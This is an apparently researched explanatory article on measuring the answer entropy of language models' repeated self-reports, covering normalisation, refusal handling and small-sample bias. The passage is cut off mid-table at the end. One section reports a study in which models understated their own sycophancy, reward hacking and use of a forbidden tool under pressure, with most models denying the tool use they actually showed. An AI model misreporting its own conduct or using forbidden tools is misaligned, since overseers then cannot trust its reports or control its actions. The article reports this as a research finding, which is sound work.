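# Answer entropy of repeated AI self-reports and its bias in small samples

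## Repeated self-reports and the distribution behind them

Answer entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question many times. The questions here are about the model itself, such as whether it has experiences, what it prefers, or what it would do in some situation. An answer to such a question is a categorical self-report if it must be chosen from a fixed set of options, such as yes and no or the points of a five-point scale. Entropy is calculated from how often the model gives each answer, and it summarizes the spread of the answers in a single number. When it is calculated from only a handful of answers, it is too low on average, by an amount that depends on the number of answers, the number of options, and how unevenly the answers are spread across the options.

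A researcher might ask a model the same yes/no question about itself ten times, each time in a new conversation, and get "yes" nine times and "no" once. If the researcher had asked only once, the answer would most likely have been "yes", and nothing in the record would have shown that the model could also answer "no".

### Why one answer is one draw

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat a response as one realization of a random variable, which they consider too little to characterize how the model behaves.

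Temperature controls how broadly a model samples from what it has already learned, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. In the usual formula, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The odds between two tokens are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model answers with a single token and favours "yes" over "no" by 9 to 1 at temperature 1. At 0.7 the odds become about 23 to 1, and at 0.2 they become 59,049 to 1, so "no" would almost never appear. At temperature 0 the model should in principle always choose the most probable token, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation that even this setting does not make results fully deterministic.

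Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this complicates things. The final "yes" then depends on whatever reasoning happened to come first, and its overall probability is a sum over every reasoning text r that the model might produce:

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r)

That sum covers far too many possible texts to compute directly, and companies don't always let users see token probabilities or set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 that sets a non-default temperature returns an error. For Claude Fable 5.2, which always reasons, Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting. People outside these companies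 therefore have to estimate how often such a model would answer "yes" by asking it repeatedly and counting the answers.

Counting answers only makes sense if each one starts from the same context. Everything earlier in a conversation affects the probabilities of the next token, so if a researcher asks a question ten times in one conversation, each answer after the first depends on the ones before it. How much this matters seems to vary with the model. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, compared questionnaires with and without the earlier questions and answers in view. Keeping the history made answers more variable in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less variable in larger ones. Using a fresh conversation for each answer avoids the problem. From here on, "sample" means one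 answer from one fresh conversation, and N is the number of samples per question.

Each sample is drawn from the answer distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer under one fixed wording and one set of settings. Changing the phrasing, the order of the options or the temperature creates a new distribution to estimate. Researchers see only the share of samples that fall on each option. If n of N samples fall on an option, the estimate of its probability is n/N, which in the running example gives 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The true probabilities could be those, or 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.97 and 0.03.

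Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe how to obtain such shares. The researcher fixes the prompt and the settings, runs the task N times with no prior context, collects the responses, and groups those that mean the same thing. They want the grouping validated too, because it is part of the measurement. Refusals also have to be classified, either as their own answer category or as missing values, and the choice changes the number of options. They also point out that rare answers may never appear in a finite number of runs, so the number of different answers observed depends on N. They treat separate runs as independent, an assumption that users of a closed model cannot verify.

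### What researchers ask, and why they want a number

Questions about experience get most of the public attention, but researchers also ask models about their personality, their values and how they would behave. Tosato and colleagues gave models two standard personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and mapped the answers onto the dimensions that sociologists use for human values. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models report and predict about themselves with how they behave in tests of traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

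Researchers also differ in why they want a measure of stability. Tosato and colleagues are concerned with safe deployment, since a model that serves as a tutor or a therapeutic chatbot should not change character between sessions. Both the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST treat consistent performance as essential in high-risk uses. Tosato and colleagues also criticize early personality studies of language models for relying on single measurements. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's expression of values is a distribution, and that reducing it to a mean discards the variation.

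A single answer is especially weak evidence when much depends on how it is interpreted. If a model reports distress in one conversation, it could be the answer the model almost always gives to that question, or a one-in-twenty answer that somebody happened to screenshot. These cases call for quite different reactions, whatever one thinks the words reveal about the model, and only asking the question repeatedly can distinguish them.

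The spread of repeated self-reports depends, though, on what a study changes between repetitions. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their experiments 250 times at temperature 0 while shuffling the order of the questions or paraphrasing them. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters showed standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. That spread comes mainly from the changes in presentation, so it differs from the spread of answers under one fixed wording, which the nine-to-one example describes.

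### Stable scores from noisy answers

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, show how a set of self-reports can be both steady and erratic. They built a questionnaire for language models, the 48-item Pinocchio Inventory. Half of the items form a scale for claims that developers tend to train models to deny, such as distress, loss of control and a desire for power ("Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me"). The other half cover warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning ("Even little things can make me happy"). The prompt presents the task as a psychometric questionnaire and asks for a single integer on the response scale. The model answers each item once, at temperature 1.0, in a separate context window so that no answer can influence another. A scale score is the average of 24 answers, rescaled to 0–1.

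To check stability, the team retested 41 models from an earlier study of theirs about eight months later, using the original wordings. The two sets of scale scores correlated at r = .93, where 1 would mean that the models kept the same relative positions. Single items were much less stable, with correlations averaging about .56 and mostly falling between .39 and .76.

Changes that the companies made to their models in the meantime probably do not explain the noise. The earlier study had accidentally given the models some items twice, and even within that study the two sets of answers correlated at only about .53. The noise was therefore already present in the individual draws, and the eight months added almost nothing to it. Averaging across items removes most of it. By a standard formula from test theory, about a dozen items of that reliability give a scale reliability of .93, and the inventory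 has twice as many per scale.

Plisiecki and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0. Always taking the most probable token would have removed the noise, but in any study of this kind it would also make the answers to a repeated item identical by construction, so the item's perfect reliability of 1.0 would be meaningless. They also note that these models answer ordinary users at temperature 1.0.

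The self-report is stable at the level of the scale, in the sense that models which score high keep scoring high. But r = .93 describes the ordering of 41 models, and doesn't show how any one of them distributes its answers to a given question. The item correlations don't show this either. An item can correlate poorly with itself because each model's answers vary a lot, or because the models differ so little on it that small variations change their order. With one completion per item, the inventory samples each of a model's 48 answer distributions only once. A model that answers 4 to an item might always answer 4, or it might split evenly between 1 and 7 and only occasionally answer 4. Distinguishing these cases would take repeated samples of the same item.

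### Thirty answers to the same question

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, asked a Google Gemini model twelve questions thirty times each, at temperature 0.7 and with a fresh conversation for every trial. They wanted to know whether a report of experience is a fixed, repeatable output or something closer to indecision. Four of the questions asked about subjective experience, each after an opening turn that directed the model to attend to its own processing. As a baseline, they also asked four philosophical questions with no settled answer, including free will, and four questions with answers that anyone could check, such as a derivative.

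The answers were free text, so a language model compressed each one into a core claim. For the experience and philosophy questions, the claim was a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) and a brief reason. Balani and Panda then converted each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured the similarity of all 435 pairs among the thirty claims, and defined instability as one minus the average similarity. Instability averaged 0.343 for the experience questions, 0.192 for the philosophical ones and 0.105 for the checkable ones, and every experience question scored higher than every question in the other groups.

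The ordering is clear enough for this one model, but the score mixes changes in stance with changes in wording. Thirty claims that all take the stance "uncertain" but give different reasons would register as unstable, although the model never changed its position. An "affirms" and a "denies" followed by similar words might score as close together. Balani and Panda acknowledge that this sort of similarity does not reliably separate a paraphrase from a change of position.

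The stances avoid this problem. Thirty samples sorted into four options are a fully categorical self-report, so answer entropy can be calculated from their counts. The paper doesn't report those counts, which would be useful for showing whether the model's answer varies or only its explanation.

### Nine "yes" and one "no"

Lopsided counts like those of the running example are probably typical. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test of 100 combinations of an opinion question and an assigned persona, with 50 calls for each. In 57 of the combinations the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer in more than 90% of the calls. A nine-to-one split is therefore more varied than most of these results. The model was giving opinions in an assumed character, though, so the figures may not carry over to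 questions about the model itself.

The distribution behind such a split can also produce other splits. Suppose the samples are independent and the true probability of "yes" is exactly 0.9. A researcher who repeats the ten conversations will then get nine "yes" and one "no" only 39% of the time. About 35% of the time all ten answers will be "yes", and the question will look settled. There will be eight "yes" answers 19% of the time, and seven or fewer the remaining 7%.

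The same uncertainty applies in reverse, and this is the direction that matters in practice, since the researcher has the counts and wants the probability. Quite different models produce a nine-to-one result without much strain:

| True probability of "yes" | Chance of nine "yes" and one "no" in ten samples |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.70 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

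An even split fits the ten answers poorly, but probabilities of 0.7 and 0.99 are both plausible. Two fresh conversations would end in different answers 42% of the time at 0.7 and about 2% of the time at 0.99. A measure of spread should distinguish sharply between these two models, yet the ten answers could easily have come from either.

Published studies sometimes use only a few samples. Zhang and colleagues, in a side test that had models pick an emoji to match a tweet, measured the entropy of answers from five runs per query. Whether the count is five, ten or thirty, researchers need to work out what they can infer from the observed answers about the model's true answer distribution, and how far off the entropy is when they calculate it as if the observed shares were the true ones.

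## Shannon entropy and normalized entropy of an answer distribution

Information theory measures the surprise of a model's answer as log(1/p), where p is the answer's probability, so rarer answers are more surprising. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An answer that is certain has a surprise of 0 bits, an answer with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The joint probability of two independent samples is the product of their separate probabilities, so the logarithm makes their joint surprise the sum of their separate surprises.

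Suppose that the model in the running example really does answer "yes" with probability 0.9. A "yes" then has a surprise of 0.152 bits and a "no" has 3.322 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over many samples, so each answer counts in proportion to its probability:

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

The "no" supplies about 70% of that total, although it makes up only a tenth of the answers.

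For K options with probabilities p₁ to p_K, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give the general definition:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

An option that the model never chooses adds nothing to the entropy, because p log p goes to zero as p does. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K options are equally likely. Researchers who don't know the probabilities can put the observed shares into the formula instead, which gives the plug-in estimate. Nine "yes" answers and one "no" give a plug-in estimate of 0.469 bits, even if the model's true entropy is different.

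Many other formulas are also zero for a certain answer and largest for an even split, but Shannon entropy is distinguished by how it handles choices made in stages. Suppose a model either refuses or answers, and an answer is either "yes" or "no". The total entropy should then be the entropy of refusing versus answering, plus the entropy of "yes" versus "no" multiplied by how often the model answers. Two milder requirements are that small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the entropy, and that more equally likely options give more entropy. Shannon entropy is the only formula that meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

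Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives ecologists a more concrete interpretation of entropy. In base 2, it is the minimum average number of yes/no questions needed to identify a sampled species. The same interpretation applies to a model's answers. Identifying which of four equally likely answers a model gave takes two questions. The average can be less than one question per sample, such as the 0.469 in the running example, because one question can cover several samples. For a pair of samples from that example, asking "Were both 'yes'?" identifies both answers 81% of the time. With follow-up questions for the other cases, the average is 1.29 questions per pair, or 0.645 per sample. Longer batches bring it closer to 0.469.

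### Yes/no questions

With only two options, entropy depends entirely on the share of the less common answer.

| Share of the less common answer | Entropy (bits) | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.056 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.199 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 30% | 0.881 | 0.611 | 1.84 |
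| 40% | 0.971 | 0.673 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.693 | 2.00 |

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, so multiplying a value in bits by 0.693 converts it to nats. Papers often write only "log", and it's worth checking which base they mean, because the entropy of an even yes/no split is 1 in bits and 0.693 in nats.

The effective number of answers is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. It equals 2^H with H in bits, or e^H with H in nats, and is 1.38 in the running example. Jost argues that this number matches the ordinary idea of variety better than entropy does. A habitat with sixteen equally common species has an entropy of 4 bits and one with eight has 3 bits, yet most people would call the first twice as diverse. The effective numbers of species, 16 and 8, match that judgment.

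The entropy of yes/no answers rises steeply near unanimity and hardly at all near an even split. Raising the minority share from 0% to 10% adds 0.469 bits, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds 0.029, about a sixteenth as much. The slope at a minority share p is log₂((1−p)/p), which is the difference in surprise between the two answers. This difference is large when "no" is very rare, so turning a few "yes" answers into "no" raises entropy considerably. It shrinks toward zero as the answers become equally common, so the same change then has little effect.

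Entropy is therefore good at separating a model that never says "no" from one that says it occasionally, but poor at separating a 60–40 split from a 50–50 one. The steepness also makes the plug-in estimate change in large steps. Ten yes/no samples can produce only six values (0, 0.469, 0.722, 0.881, 0.971 and 1), and the first dissenting answer raises the estimate by almost half of the range.

### Dividing by the number of options

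The maximum entropy is 1 bit for two options, 1.585 bits for three and 2.322 bits for five. Normalized entropy divides the entropy H by this maximum, giving H / log K for K options, so it always ranges from 0 to 1. It has no unit because changing the base of the logarithm scales the numerator and denominator equally. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used it to compare models' answers to 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which offer different numbers of choices.

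Normalized entropy depends on which categories the researcher counts in K, so the same answers can get different scores. An even split between "yes" and "no" has a normalized entropy of 1.0 if those are the only two categories. If the researcher also counts a refusal category that the model never used, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the maximum rises to 1.585 bits and the normalized entropy falls to 0.63. Adding the same unused category lowers the running example's score from 0.47 to 0.30.

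Setting K to the number of distinct options that appear in the samples works badly. If all the answers agree, K is 1, log K is 0, and the score is zero divided by zero. The score can also fall when the answers become more spread out. Suppose a model answers a five-point question ten times, with five 4s and five 5s. K is then 2, and the score is 1.0, the highest possible. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the entropy would rise from 1 to 1.361 bits, but K would be 3 and the score would fall to 0.86. Setting K to 5, the number of options offered, gives 0.43 and 0.59, which at least puts the two results in the right order. A K based on observed options would also change with N.

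Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use a different divisor. They gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, with deterministic decoding, and divided the entropy of the answers by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. This makes some sense for their mathematics problems, where every paraphrase could produce a different number. But they sorted answers to their factual questions into only three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted). With eight paraphrases and three labels, the score cannot exceed log 3 / log 8, or 0.53, so a score of 0.5 is close to the maximum. Adding paraphrases would lower the score even if the share of answers under each label stayed the same.

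Normalizing by the number of options offered seems the best default, provided the researcher fixes the list before collecting answers and reports the unnormalized entropy and K alongside. Scores from different kinds of question still aren't comparable, since an even split between two answers scores 1.0 on a yes/no question, 0.43 on a five-point scale and 0.36 on a seven-point scale. The lower scores are arguably correct because the model used a smaller share of the longer scales, but normalized entropy also changes with K when that share is constant. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) shows this with cases where the effective number is half the number of categories. Normalized entropy is then log(K/2) / log K, which is 0.5 with four categories, 0.67 with eight, 0.75 with sixteen and 0.89 with 512, and approaches 1 as K grows.

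A normalized entropy of 0.6 can describe a yes/no question with fairly lopsided answers or a seven-point question on which the model uses about three points equally. If the two are averaged into a single stability score for a questionnaire, the score depends on the mix of question formats as well as on the model.

### Refusals and answers that fit no option

Models don't always choose one of the listed answers. Suppose ten fresh conversations produce six "yes" answers, one "no" and three refusals. The researcher could count these in three obvious ways, which give very different results.

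| Treatment of the three refusals | Shares | Entropy (bits) | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 1.295 | 0.82 |
| Left out | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.592 | 0.59 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.971 | 0.97 |

Unnormalized entropy is highest when refusals get their own category, but normalized entropy is highest when they count as "no".

Published studies have used all of these treatments. *My Answer is C* (2024) kept refusals as a category that included both choosing an offered "Refused" option and declining to answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) left refusals out of its answer distributions and reported them separately. Its similarity measure relied on the order of the options, and a refusal has no natural place in that order. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) had a language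 model code each response as 1 if it reported a subjective experience, and as 0 if it denied one, failed to report one or only discussed the question intellectually.

That last coding is reasonable for measuring how often models report experience, because a refusal isn't a report, but it is a poor basis for measuring spread. A model that alternated between a flat denial and a remark that philosophers disagree would get 0 every time, so its entropy would be zero. The labels that Faghih and colleagues use for factual questions have a similar effect, since a model that gave a different wrong date for every paraphrase of a question would be labeled "incorrect" every time and look perfectly stable.

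For self-reports, a separate refusal category is usually better. Refusing to say whether one has experiences is a different answer from "no", and switching between the two is a form of instability that a researcher would want to see. The staged property of entropy also makes it easy to recover the entropy with refusals excluded. In the table above, refusing versus answering has an entropy of 0.881 bits. "Yes" versus "no" has an entropy of 0.592 bits and comes up in 70% of the conversations, so it adds 0.414 bits, for a total of 1.295. The total can therefore be calculated from the refusal rate and the entropy of the remaining answers, and reporting these two figures also shows whether the model varies in its answer or in whether it gives one.

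Refusals can outnumber all other answers. In *My Answer is C*, the refusal rate reached 51.4% for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, so excluding refusals would have discarded about half of that model's samples. The rate was under 10% for the 70-billion-parameter version. It was generally lower when the prompt constrained the answer format more tightly, so the refusal rate, like the rest of the answer distribution, depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model.

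Unparseable answers are a different problem, because a reply that hits the length limit before it reaches "yes" or "no" reveals more about the set-up than about the model's position. Better parsing can recover some unparseable answers. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes rules that look first for an exact match with an option, then for common variations, and then for combinations of the two, so that "A" and "I would choose option A" count as the same answer. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats 26 and 26.00 as the same number. Without such rules, differences in formatting would be counted as differences in the answer.

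Responses that still can't be parsed are best left out of the entropy and reported as a count, or replaced with new samples. Both methods can bias the entropy if parsing fails more often for one answer than another. For example, a model might say "yes" in one word but write three paragraphs before "no" and exceed the length limit. Dropping the failures would then remove mostly "no" answers and make the model look more consistent than it is. A high failure rate is a reason to fix the prompt or the length limit and start again.

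### What the score leaves out

Entropy depends on the probabilities of the answers, not on which answer has which probability. For a question about consciousness, nine "yes" answers and one "no" have the same entropy, 0.469 bits, as nine "no" answers and one "yes". Two models with the same entropy could usually give opposite answers, and a model's usual answer could reverse after an update without changing its entropy. A table of entropies should therefore include the most common answer beside each value.

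Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the options on a rating scale. On a five-point agreement scale, a model that splits evenly between 4 and 5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model that splits evenly between 1 and 5, although only the second contradicts itself. Their standard deviations differ, at 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Studies that use ordered options should therefore report the standard deviation or the full counts alongside the entropy.

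A much simpler measure is the share of the most common answer, which Faghih and colleagues also report. On a yes/no question it holds the same information as entropy, since a top share of 90% always means 0.469 bits, and most readers will find 90% easier to understand. With three or more options, the same top share can correspond to different entropies. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and a single alternative the other 40%, its entropy is 0.971 bits. If the other 40% is spread evenly over four alternatives, the entropy is 1.771 bits. Arana and colleagues prefer entropy because simpler counts, such as the winning margin, ignore how the minority answers are distributed. The disagreement rate, the probability that two independent samples differ, also takes the minority answers into account.

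### Steady answers and accurate ones

On questions with a known answer, low entropy is moderately associated with being right. Arana and colleagues put 130 prompts to four OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025, drew five samples for each prompt at temperature 0.7, and used the AUC to measure how well entropy separated right from wrong majority answers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It was 0.656 for multiple-choice questions and 0.680 for mathematical word problems. It was 0.963 for prompts that required a particular format, but the two "answers" there were passing and failing the format check, so the entropy was computed from whether each sample was right or wrong.

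A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong, or do so for reasons unrelated to the question. Shi and Scherrer give the example of a model that always picks the first option. If the options stay in the same order, its entropy is zero and it looks completely certain, but its answer changes when the order is reversed.

Self-reports have no answer key to give them even moderate support. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience, and the models consistently denied being sentient. This consistency couldn't show whether the models internally represented the denials as true, so Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers on the models' internal activity. They found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.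 Kaiser and Enderby say that whether the denials are correct is a further question with no empirical answer.

More samples would not close this gap. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and mid-sized models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 after each turn of a conversation. They calculated each rating by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. The mean of repeated answers would approach this same value, so sampling noise can't explain the results. They then compared the ratings with probes, which estimate a state from a model's internal activity. The ratings were only weakly related to the probed state before the question. A positive and significant association appeared in only 13 of 32 combinations of model and state, and in those the probe explained an average of 2% of the variation in ratings. The ratings also changed little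 when the question was about the user's state instead. The probes passed two separate checks, though they are imperfect measures too.

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including tests for sycophancy, reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule) and lying under pressure. Each test has many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is a school or university subject, and the study measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The study then describes the situation to the model and asks in how many out of 100 such cases it would give up the correct answer. A parallel version asks about capable AI agents in general.

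The models' predictions about themselves were repeatable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 between one half of the repeated predictions and the other. But they were nearly useless for predicting the measured rates, with an average correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.16 when the models were asked about AI agents in general. Showing the models the exact test items raised these correlations to 0.24 and 0.28, so asking models about themselves still gave no advantage.

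The form of the answers differed much more. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, the researchers changed only the subject of the final question. Asked about themselves, the models gave the same percentage for every condition in 29% of the model-test combinations, and 72% of their individual answers were exactly 0. With a generic AI assistant as the subject, the figures were 12% and 49%. The researchers attribute the difference to "would you" inviting a statement of policy ("I would not"), while the generic question invites an estimate of frequency. The models answered at temperature 0, so these figures measure sameness across situations rather than entropy across repeated samples of one question. But a stock denial would also have low entropy on repetition, and a model can give one without knowing anything about its own behaviour.

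How bad the behaviour sounds also seems to affect the answers. When the reward-hacking question explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points, a Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and the number of distinct predictions from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 14 to 2. The added detail made the answers more uniform but not more accurate on this test.

A uniform denial can still be true. One of the nine tests, PropensityBench, puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. Every model flatly denied that it would use the forbidden tool. GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, did not use it in any of the ten final test conditions. The other models understated their actual rate of use by an average of 42 percentage points.

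## Why small samples make entropy look too low

If the model in the running example says "yes" with probability 0.9, its true entropy is 0.469 bits. In ten-sample studies, the plug-in estimate is exactly right when the answers split nine to one, which happens 39% of the time. The estimate is zero when the answers are unanimous (35%), and too high, at 0.722 bits or more, in nearly all other cases. Weighted by probability, the estimates average 0.385 bits, 18% below the true value.

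An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over repeated studies and the true value, here −0.084 bits. Bias is a property of the method, and the estimate from any one study can still be too high or too low. It matters because repeating the study doesn't remove it. If a thousand researchers each asked ten times and averaged their entropy estimates, the result would be close to 0.385 bits, still about 0.084 bits too low.

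### Averaging over a curve

The observed shares are unbiased. If the true share of "no" is 10%, then "no" makes up 10% of the answers on average over many studies, whether each study uses five samples or five hundred. The bias appears when the researcher calculates entropy from those shares, because the entropy formula is curved.

If a model answers "no" 10% of the time, its answer entropy is 0.469 bits. Two researchers might each ask it ten times, with one never getting "no" and the other getting it twice. Their estimates of the "no" share, 0% and 20%, average to the correct 10%, but their entropy estimates, 0 and 0.722 bits, average to only 0.361. Equal errors in the share don't cancel in the entropy, because overestimating the share by ten points adds 0.253 bits, while underestimating it by ten points subtracts 0.469.

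A function with this shape is concave, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Jensen's inequality extends the idea from two points to any number: the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Let p̂_k be the observed share of option k, p_k its true probability, and E the average over repeated studies. Each option contributes f(p) = −p ln p to the entropy. The second derivative of f is −1/p, which is always negative, so f is concave. Then

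E[H(p̂)] = Σ E[f(p̂_k)] ≤ Σ f(E[p̂_k]) = Σ f(p_k) = H(p)

The inequality is Jensen's, and the next step holds because the shares are right on average. Arora and colleagues give essentially this proof. The two sides are equal only when one answer is certain, because then the shares never vary. The proof doesn't require independent samples, so the plug-in estimate is also too low on average when the samples are dependent, provided the shares are still right on average.

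Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. For that, Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, splits the plug-in estimate into two parts:

H(p̂) = −Σ p̂_k ln p_k − Σ p̂_k ln(p̂_k / p_k)

The first sum is the average surprise of the observed answers, calculated from the true probabilities. Its average over repeated studies is exactly H(p). The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed shares are from the true probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The bias is therefore minus the average divergence.

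The entropy estimate is biased low because observed shares fit the answers they came from better than the true probabilities do, which makes those answers look less surprising than they were. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, nine "yes" answers and one "no" have an average surprise of 0.522 bits. The observed shares give 0.469 bits, and the difference of 0.053 is the divergence for that study.

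### The leading term

To estimate the average divergence, write d_k for the error p̂_k − p_k in each share. When the errors are small compared with the probabilities, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

p̂_k ln(p̂_k / p_k) ≈ d_k + d_k² / (2p_k)

The errors add up to zero across the options, because the observed shares and the true probabilities both add up to 1. Only the squared terms are left. With N independent samples, the average of d_k² is p_k(1 − p_k)/N, the usual variance of a share. Dividing by 2p_k leaves (1 − p_k)/(2N) for each option, and summing over K options gives

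bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N) nats, or −0.72(K − 1)/N bits

The leading term of the bias depends only on the number of samples and the number of options, regardless of how likely each option is. A rare option's share varies less from study to study than a common one's, but the entropy curve bends more sharply near zero, and these two effects balance in the leading term. Adding that amount back to the estimate is called the Miller–Madow correction. With ten samples, it is 0.07 bits for a yes/no question, 0.29 for a five-point scale and 0.43 for a seven-point scale, and doubling the number of samples halves these values.

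K must be the number of options that the model has some chance of giving. An option with a probability of one in a million therefore adds a full 1/(2N) nats to the predicted bias, while an option with a probability of zero adds nothing, even though a study of ten samples could not tell the two apart. Paninski describes this as a discontinuity at the edge of the space of distributions. A refusal category that a model almost never uses lies at that edge.

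The psychologist George Miller published the formula in 1955, in *Note on the bias of information estimates*. Basharin (1959), in *On a Statistical Estimate for the Entropy of a Sequence of Independent Random Variables*, calculated the mean and variance of the plug-in estimate. He showed that the estimate is biased but consistent, meaning that it approaches the true entropy as N grows, and that its errors eventually follow a bell curve. Miller's derivation had a gap, because the series for the logarithm doesn't converge for every possible sample. Paninski closes the gap by showing that the samples for which it doesn't converge become too rare to matter as N grows. Paninski also proves a more general version, in which the number of options may grow along with N. This version requires the expected count of even the rarest option to become large, which is a demanding condition for lopsided self-reports.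 In the running example, the expected number of "no" answers is one.

For small samples, Paninski's bound is more dependable because it holds for every N and every answer distribution. It puts the bias of the plug-in estimate between −ln(1 + (K − 1)/N) nats and zero. With ten yes/no samples, the estimate is therefore at most 0.138 bits too low on average, whatever the model's probabilities are.

### Every result of five samples

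When a yes/no question is sampled only a few times, a short table can list every possible result, so no approximation is needed. The two columns on the right show how often each result occurs for a model that answers "yes" and "no" equally often and for one that answers "no" 10% of the time.

| "No" answers out of five | Plug-in estimate (bits) | Chance, even split | Chance, 10% "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
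| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 15.6% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 0.971 | 31.3% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.971 | 31.3% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.722 | 15.6% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 0.001% |
| **Average estimate** | | **0.832 bits** | **0.316 bits** |
| **True entropy** | | **1 bit** | **0.469 bits** |

Five yes/no samples can produce only three entropy estimates: 0, 0.722 and 0.971 bits. An odd number of answers cannot split evenly, so the estimate for a model equally likely to answer yes or no is always below the true entropy of 1 bit.

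The 10% model has a true entropy of 0.469 bits, which lies between 0 and 0.722, the two lowest estimates that five samples can give, so no study of five samples can get it right. In 59% of studies the answers are unanimous and the model looks completely consistent. In the other 41% the estimate is too high by at least 0.25 bits. The method is still biased downward because the zeros pull the average down further than the high values pull it up. A plug-in estimate of zero from five samples is therefore weak evidence that the true entropy is zero, and researchers need confidence limits to determine what they can conclude from a unanimous result.

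Listing every result becomes tedious with more options, since five samples on a five-point scale can come out in 126 different ways. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, give an exact formula that avoids this by handling one option at a time. The count of a single option follows a binomial distribution, so the average plug-in estimate is

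E[H(p̂)] = Σ_k Σ_j f(j/N) × C(N, j) × p_k^j × (1 − p_k)^(N−j)

where j runs from 0 to N and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of N. A spreadsheet can do this, and Columbia University's *Estimation of information-theoretic quantities and discrete distributions* offers code for it. For a model that uses all five points of a scale equally, the true entropy is 2.322 bits. Five samples give 1.614 on average and ten give 1.984. The shortfall at five samples is 0.71 bits, about four times the 0.17 for an evenly split yes/no question, and the factor K − 1 in the leading term leads one to expect just that.

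### Where the approximation breaks down

Because the exact averages are available, it is easy to check how well the leading term does. Harris worked out the next term of the series in 1975, and Jiao and colleagues quote it. In nats, it is

(1 − Σ 1/p_k) / (12N²)

The table compares both approximations with the exact averages, all in bits.

| Share of "no" | N | True entropy | Exact average | Predicted by leading term | With Harris's term added |
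|---|---|---|---|---|---|
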